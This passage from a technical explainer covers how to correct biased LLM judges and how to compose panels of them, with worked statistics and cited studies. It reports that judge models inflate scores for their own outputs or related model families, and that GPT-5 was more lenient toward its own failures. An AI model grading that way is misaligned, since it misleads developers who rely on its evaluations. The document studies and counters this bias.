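The older remedies in the same test reduced the errors by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. They include averaging over both orders, PORTIA, CalibraEval and length control, none of which learns its correction from human verdicts. CaLLM had an advantage because it learned from four-fifths of each dataset, or about 59,000 human verdicts for PKU and 570 for MT-Bench. Platt scaling is a fairer baseline because it uses the same labels, but it applies one correction to all confidence levels. It raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on average, so roughly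 3.2 points of CaLLM's 4.6-point gain come from varying the correction between comparisons.

Even those points may not all come from removing bias. With tens of thousands of labels and a description of each pair, the program can also learn what the raters like, much as a reward model does. If the raters prefer long answers, a judge that matches them will too. The paper warns that lower error within groups doesn't guarantee fairness, because CaLLM may not protect groups that are missing from the labelled data or that the embeddings can't reveal. CaLLM also inherits the raters' biases. If they mark down dialect, naming the dialect group will teach the judge to copy that penalty more closely.

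### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who only wants to know how often a system succeeds can reverse the formula that showed earlier why a poor judge can still rank systems correctly. If θ is the true share of good answers, and the judge passes a share t of those and a share f of the bad ones, its pass rate is

p = t × θ + f × (1 − θ) = f + (t − f) × θ

Solving this for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

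θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The developer gets p from the judge's verdicts, and t and f from a sample that both the judge and people have rated.

The correction can go wrong when the judge's error rates differ between two systems. Suppose Systems A and B both give good answers 60% of the time. The judge passes 90% of good answers from either system. It also passes 10% of A's bad answers and 30% of B's. A's pass rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, and B's is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%. A developer who pools the human labels for the two systems finds that the judge passes 20% of bad answers and uses that figure for both.

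| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Judge's pass rate | 58% | 66% | 8 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 54.3% | 65.7% | 11.4 points |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The pooled correction widens the false gap. It subtracts the same f from both pass rates and divides both results by t − f, which is 0.7 here, so the gap grows from 8 points to 8 / 0.7 = 11.4 points. It widens the gap for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, whether or not the gap is real. The corrected figures look more trustworthy because they use human labels, but the comparison between the two systems is less accurate.

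Differences like this are realistic. In the coding test described earlier, GPT-5 was far more lenient towards its own failures than towards those of unrelated models. Developers therefore have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each system, and again when a new version may make different mistakes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, contrast this approach with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't estimate t and f at all. For one system, PPI works like this:

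1. The judge marks a large number of the system's answers, and the developer calculates the pass rate.
2. People mark a random sample of the answers, which the judge marks too.
3. The developer subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample from the human one.
4. The developer adds this difference to the pass rate from the first step.

As a formula, with N answers that only the judge marks and n that people mark as well:

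θ = (1/N) × Σ judgeᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (humanᵢ − judgeᵢ)

Each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In a typical sample of 100 of System B's answers, people pass 60. The judge passes 54 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40, for a total of 66. The human pass rate minus the judge's is −6 points, and adding that difference to the judge's 66% gives 60%. For System A, people pass 60 of 100 and the judge passes 58, so the difference is +2 points and the corrected rate is again 60%. If the developer pools the two samples, the average difference is −2 points, and the corrected rates are 56% for System A and 64% for System B. The false gap stays at 8 points, which is smaller than 11.4 points.

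A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they match human verdicts less closely. The table shows the margin of error for each method with 100 human labels per system, assuming the judge marks an unlimited number of further answers.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| Correction with the system's own error rates | ±7.4 points | ±12.1 points |
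| PPI | ±6.2 points | ±8.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points | ±7.5 points |

For System B, correcting with error rates is worse than ignoring the judge. The estimate of f comes from only about 40 bad answers, and dividing by t − f = 0.6 magnifies the uncertainty. Unlike PPI, this correction also leaves out the most direct evidence in the sample, that people passed 60 of the 100 answers.

The sample has to be random. Sending the judge's most uncertain cases to people is a good way to correct those cases, but the judge is probably wrong more often on those cases than on the rest. A developer who uses these labels in PPI without reweighting them will get the wrong average.

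### How far can a judge stretch the labels?

In this setting, a judge's usefulness depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, n human labels used in PPI++ are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. So 100 human labels are as informative as about 270 for System A, where ρ² is 0.63, and about 160 for System B, where ρ² is 0.39.

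In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 of the 90 correct ones, so half of the failures it reports are false alarms. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels are worth 180. If the judge instead misses one of the 10 wrong answers and fails 9 correct ones, the 100 labels are worth only about 164. As the accuracy of both the model and the judge approaches 100%, the best case approaches 200.

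The limit doesn't apply to System A, because the judge is right about 90% of A's answers, while A is right only 60% of the time. It does apply to the newest models, for which no better judge may exist. A reference answer can make a judge more accurate than the model, but when each question has one correct answer, writing a reference for every question takes about as much human work as labelling the whole test. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

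Shen and colleagues try to get slightly better estimates from a small sample. Their method estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge verdicts most likely. It also restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 failures in the sample, the method keeps its estimate of the share of all failures the judge catches between about 67% and 87%. This limits how much an extreme estimate from a small sample can distort the result.

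This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Since the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The gains are largest when labels are scarce.

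If the ranges are wrong, the result will be somewhat biased. When failures are rare, the judge's false-alarm rate matters most. If 5% of answers fail, a small error in that rate shifts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the share of failures the judge catches (0.95 / 0.05 = 19).

### Testing whether the judge can replace a rater

Before correcting a judge, a team may want to know whether the judge can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test that leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. In tests with six models on ten datasets, closed models such as GPT-4o passed in some cases and did better than the open ones.

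The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human ratings each and measures how well the ratings agree. It then replaces one rating per item with the model's and measures agreement again. The model passes if agreement is not meaningfully lower. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

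A model that passes the test is about as useful as one more rater. A judge that shares the raters' dislike of a dialect will pass more easily because of it. Like any measure of overall agreement, the test can also miss errors that mostly affect a small group.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labels depends mostly on whether the correction applies to scores, to verdicts or to an average.

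| Method | What it provides | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | scores on the human scale, in the same order | 100 to 200 |
| *RULERS* | scores from a weighted checklist | 200, with tests from 50 |
| AutoCalibrate | a better rubric | 8 to 12 per draft, plus a larger set to compare drafts |
| CaLLM | corrected confidence and verdicts | about 570 in the smallest test, 59,000 in the largest |
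| PPI and correction with error rates | the average for one system | a separate random sample for each system |
| *AltRA-Test* | a decision on replacing a rater | often about 100 items, each with several ratings |

For score mappings, Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 labels left the median error about 9% higher than at the best point in the run, and stopping after 200 left it 5% to 6% higher. Rules that tried to detect when more labels had stopped helping did worse than stopping at these fixed numbers. CaLLM needs more labels because it has to learn how the judge's errors differ between kinds of comparison. Its remaining position error on MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, was nearly five times as large as on PKU.

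Comparing two systems takes more labels than measuring one. In the example with Systems A and B, 100 labels per system and PPI++ give a margin of error of 9.5 points on the difference between them, which is too wide to rule out the judge's false 8-point gap. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 labels per system with PPI++, and about 2,050 with human labels alone.

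## Is a panel of judges fairer than one?

Correcting a judge takes human labels, and comparing two systems of similar quality can take a thousand or more labels for each system. A panel of several LLM judges needs only extra model calls. Developers who use a panel expect the quirks of different models to cancel out.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose three judges score the two bread answers from 1 to 10:

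| | Answer A (short, correct) | Answer B (long, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Judge 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Median | 7 | 6 |

A wins by majority vote, two to one. B wins on the average score, because Judge 3's strong preference for B outweighs the other two judges' mild preferences for A. A wins on the median, or middle score. *GPBam*, the German law benchmark, takes the median score of three judges, each from a different developer, so that one unusually harsh or generous grader can't decide the mark. But this also discounts an outlying score when it is the correct one.

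Another option is to give reliable judges more weight. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates reliability from the scores alone, using a model from educational testing:

P(judge j gives item i at least k) = σ(αⱼ × θᵢ − βⱼₖ)

θᵢ is the item's hidden quality, αⱼ is how sharply the judge's scores rise with quality, and the β values describe how strict the judge is. A judge whose scores barely follow θ gets an α near zero and has almost no influence. With five judges, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.521 for a plain average to 0.556 on news summaries, from 0.672 to 0.705 on dialogue, and from 0.416 to 0.426 on translations. The method never sees a right answer, though, so it infers quality from what the judges have in common. A judge that notices a flaw the others miss may lose weight for it.

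Judges can also discuss a case before the final verdict, which works quite differently from counting votes.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Cohere, combined its model Command R with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges checked answers to three sets of factual questions against a reference. The table shows their kappa with human annotators.

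| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less, but it hardly improved on its best member. GPT-4 also had an unsuitable prompt. When the researchers added an instruction not to overthink the task, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725.

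On harder questions from HotpotQA, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to several models with the accuracy people assigned. The gap varied between models with a standard deviation of 6.1 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 2.2 with the panel. The panel's errors were therefore more even across the models, which makes its ranking fairer. On another dataset, each model that also served as a judge inflated its own score more than any other judge did, and pooling the judgments reduced this bias.

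### When a majority helps

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote would be right 90% of the time. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the majority stays at 70% however many judges there are. Voting also lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. On trick questions that each judge gets right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right only 35% of the time.

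Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose nine judges, each right 70% of the time, all misjudge the same 15% of items and err independently on the rest. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time, and adding more judges who also misjudge those items cannot raise it above 85%.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so 33% is too low a baseline for models that reason at all. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

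A common way to express this is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

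| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Does the sentence follow? (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits? (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9% of the time.

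Comparing a panel with its best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because a team needs human labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Ambiguous items also lower the judges' effective-votes figure. When Kohli drew ten labels per item independently from the human labels, they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the items themselves, though the human labels still scored about twice as high as the models on this measure.

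Newer models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a set of safety questions, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the three models' average of 71%.

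Choosing judges from different companies does little to reduce this correlation. On RewardBench, it averaged 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was much lower, at 0.07, for a pair of one strong and one weak model. In Hossain and colleagues' table, the mixed panel's accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5%, below the three leading models, although they say in their introduction that mixed panels had the highest accuracy. The mixed panel did have the highest accuracy on the safety questions, at 71.3%. Adding judges with less correlated errors helps only if those judges are also accurate enough.

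Shared errors can also make a small difference between systems look certain. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, an analyst may mistakenly treat the votes as 1,000 independent observations. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately made the difference statistically significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

Some studies report larger benefits. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), panels of three different models had about 35% less bias than a single judge when scoring sentiment and toxicity, and adding a fourth or fifth model helped little more. GPBam cites a test on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks, measured by weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best of the three. Averaging may help more with marks on a scale, where a harsh judge can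 offset a lenient one, than with right-or-wrong verdicts.

### Who sits on the panel

A panel can also favour models from the same families as its members. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts. One judge from each family, which had written none of the answers, then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements.

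The researchers first calculated each judge's support for each family, which is the share of comparisons the judge decided in that family's favor, with ties counted as half. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three does not separate bias from quality, because the judge's own family may simply write better text. A simple count of a judge's votes for itself has the same problem.

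Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They compared the support a family received from its own judge with that from the other three.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference | Difference by the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
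| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi favour models from their own families equally, but the obvious method makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. As with Answer Rank Bias in the medical study, raising one family lowers the others, so the average difference of 6.7 points corresponds to about 5 points of extra support for a judge's own family.

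Quality could still explain the family effect if each judge detected merits in its relatives' answers that the others missed. To check, the researchers added blind human verdicts to a regression on a subset of the pairs, and the effect didn't shrink. The two annotators agreed only moderately, so this isn't conclusive. Familiarity explained more of the effect, since judges gave each token of a relative's text about twice the probability they gave to other text, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

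These judges were weak by current standards. They changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. A judge with a steady preference and random errors picks its preferred answer with some probability p each time, so it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma must therefore have been choosing by position. Contradictory pairs counted as ties, which probably hid some family bias.

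Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced one that had a judge from every model family. When one judge was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. The figure was 22.1% for a panel of Qwen alone and 58.3% for Gemma alone. These differences are not all due to favouritism, since any change of judges alters some verdicts and position bias accounts for much of Gemma's figure. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

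### Letting the judges talk

Discussion could correct errors that a vote can't, because one judge may point out a flaw that leads the others to change their verdicts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of discussion in *Judging with Many Minds*. One model gives a verdict, and a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement responds. The first model then keeps or revises its verdict, and the exchange runs for up to three rounds.

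The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change to the prompt. They swapped the answers, padded one of them, or claimed that most people preferred one. The table shows the results on MT-Bench when each model debated a copy of itself.

| Judge | Swapped order: alone → after one round | Padding: alone → after one round | Majority claim: alone → after one round |
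|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% → 67% | 72% → 64% | 75% → 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 77% | 72% → 67% | 78% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% → 72% | 75% → 69% | 75% → 72% |

Consistency fell in every case, and further rounds did not reliably restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but part of the drop may occur because debate makes verdicts less stable. A critic that argues against whatever the judge decided will change some verdicts at random, and the researchers didn't subtract the changes that would occur if the same debate were run twice.

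The choice of critic also matters. GPT-4o-mini scored 83% with the order swapped after debating a model whose internals had been altered to remove position bias. A "meta-judge" that reads several independent verdicts before deciding was about as consistent as a single judge and sometimes less affected by order.

Evidence on whether panels are more accurate is mixed. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that debate made small judges less accurate in every set-up tested, even though the judges had reference answers. A majority vote of three judges raised accuracy by only 0.06 points. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel of three copies of one model on whether documents supported a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panel ranged from 8.5 points better to 4.4 points worse than a single judge, but the single judge was a different version of the model. Copies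 that read the same documents can't give each other new evidence, so they mostly become stricter or more lenient.

### Separating quality from shared taste

Voting can't correct a preference that every judge on the panel shares. Suppose Judge 1 adds 4 points for headings and Judge 2 adds 2. Answer A has a quality of 6 and no headings, and Answer B has a quality of 5 and headings. Both judges give A a 6, but Judge 1 gives B a 9 and Judge 2 gives it a 7. B wins under any average with positive weights.

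The right answer can still be worked out from the scores because the judges reward headings to different degrees. Doubling Judge 2's score and subtracting Judge 1's gives 12 − 6 = 6 for A and 14 − 9 = 5 for B. This only works if someone knows that Judge 1 adds 4 points for headings and Judge 2 adds 2. If both judges added 4 points, no such calculation could help.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to infer hidden influences of this kind from the scores of 11 to 20 judges, without human labels. For numerical scores, the method works in three steps:

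1. It computes the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the others are taken into account.
2. It splits this matrix into S − L. S has few non-zero entries and captures direct links between particular judges. L captures a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. It treats the strongest factor in L as quality and the rest as confounders, such as length, and weights the judges by their connection to quality.

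A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences by dividing the judges into three groups whose errors should be unrelated.

CARE had the lowest error on all six sets of scored texts. Its headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where a plain average was already much better than the vote. Across all six, CARE's error was about 15% lower than that of a plain average. For preferences, the choice of CARE version matters. On one dataset, the first version was right 54.3% of the time, the plain average 63.4% and the second version 69.5%.

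Ahn's comparison, which included CARE as a rival to AGORA, found smaller benefits. CARE's rank correlation with human judgments was higher than the plain average's by 0.023 on summaries, 0.016 on dialogue and 0.002 on translations.

The weak point is the assumption in the third step. If the answers are about equally good but differ a lot in formatting, the judges' strongest shared factor may be a preference for headings, and CARE would use that preference as its measure of quality. A few human ratings can help identify the right factor. In a direct test, adding emojis or decorative formatting to answers moved the plain average by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's score by 0.38. Fake citations moved them by 0.33 and 0.23. CARE therefore removed only about a quarter of the effect of the judges' shared preferences.

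### Choosing the members

A panel is most useful against errors specific to one member, such as unusual severity or a preference for its own text. If one of three judges favours its own text by 0.6 points, the average rises by only 0.2. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a committee reduced self-preference under rubrics but didn't remove it.

Including a judge from every developer doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a panel averages the scores of three judges, related to Systems A, B and C, and each judge adds 0.6 points for its relative. If the panel also assesses System D, which has no relative on it, D starts 0.2 points behind the others. As with a single judge, it is safer to choose members unrelated to any system in the comparison. If there aren't enough of them, related judges can be left out of each pairwise comparison that involves their model family.

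Company names are only a rough guide to which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though no public information links the two. A team can check for this overlap by running candidate judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers and comparing their mistakes.

A panel of the most accurate individual judges can be improved slightly by including some weaker ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, examined every possible panel of five or seven from a pool of 32. On all four datasets, replacing one or two of the top judges with lower-ranked ones whose errors overlapped less made the panel more accurate and more diverse. The gain in accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and probably a little optimistic because the researchers chose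 and scored the panels on the same items.

Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how the results change with the panel's membership. Rerunning the ranking with each judge left out in turn would show whether it depends on any one of them, but not whether they all share a preference. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study chose markdown more often than people did, and a panel of those four would still favour markdown whichever one was left out. The team can detect a shared preference like this only by testing the whole panel as if it were a single judge, with pairs of answers that differ only in format.
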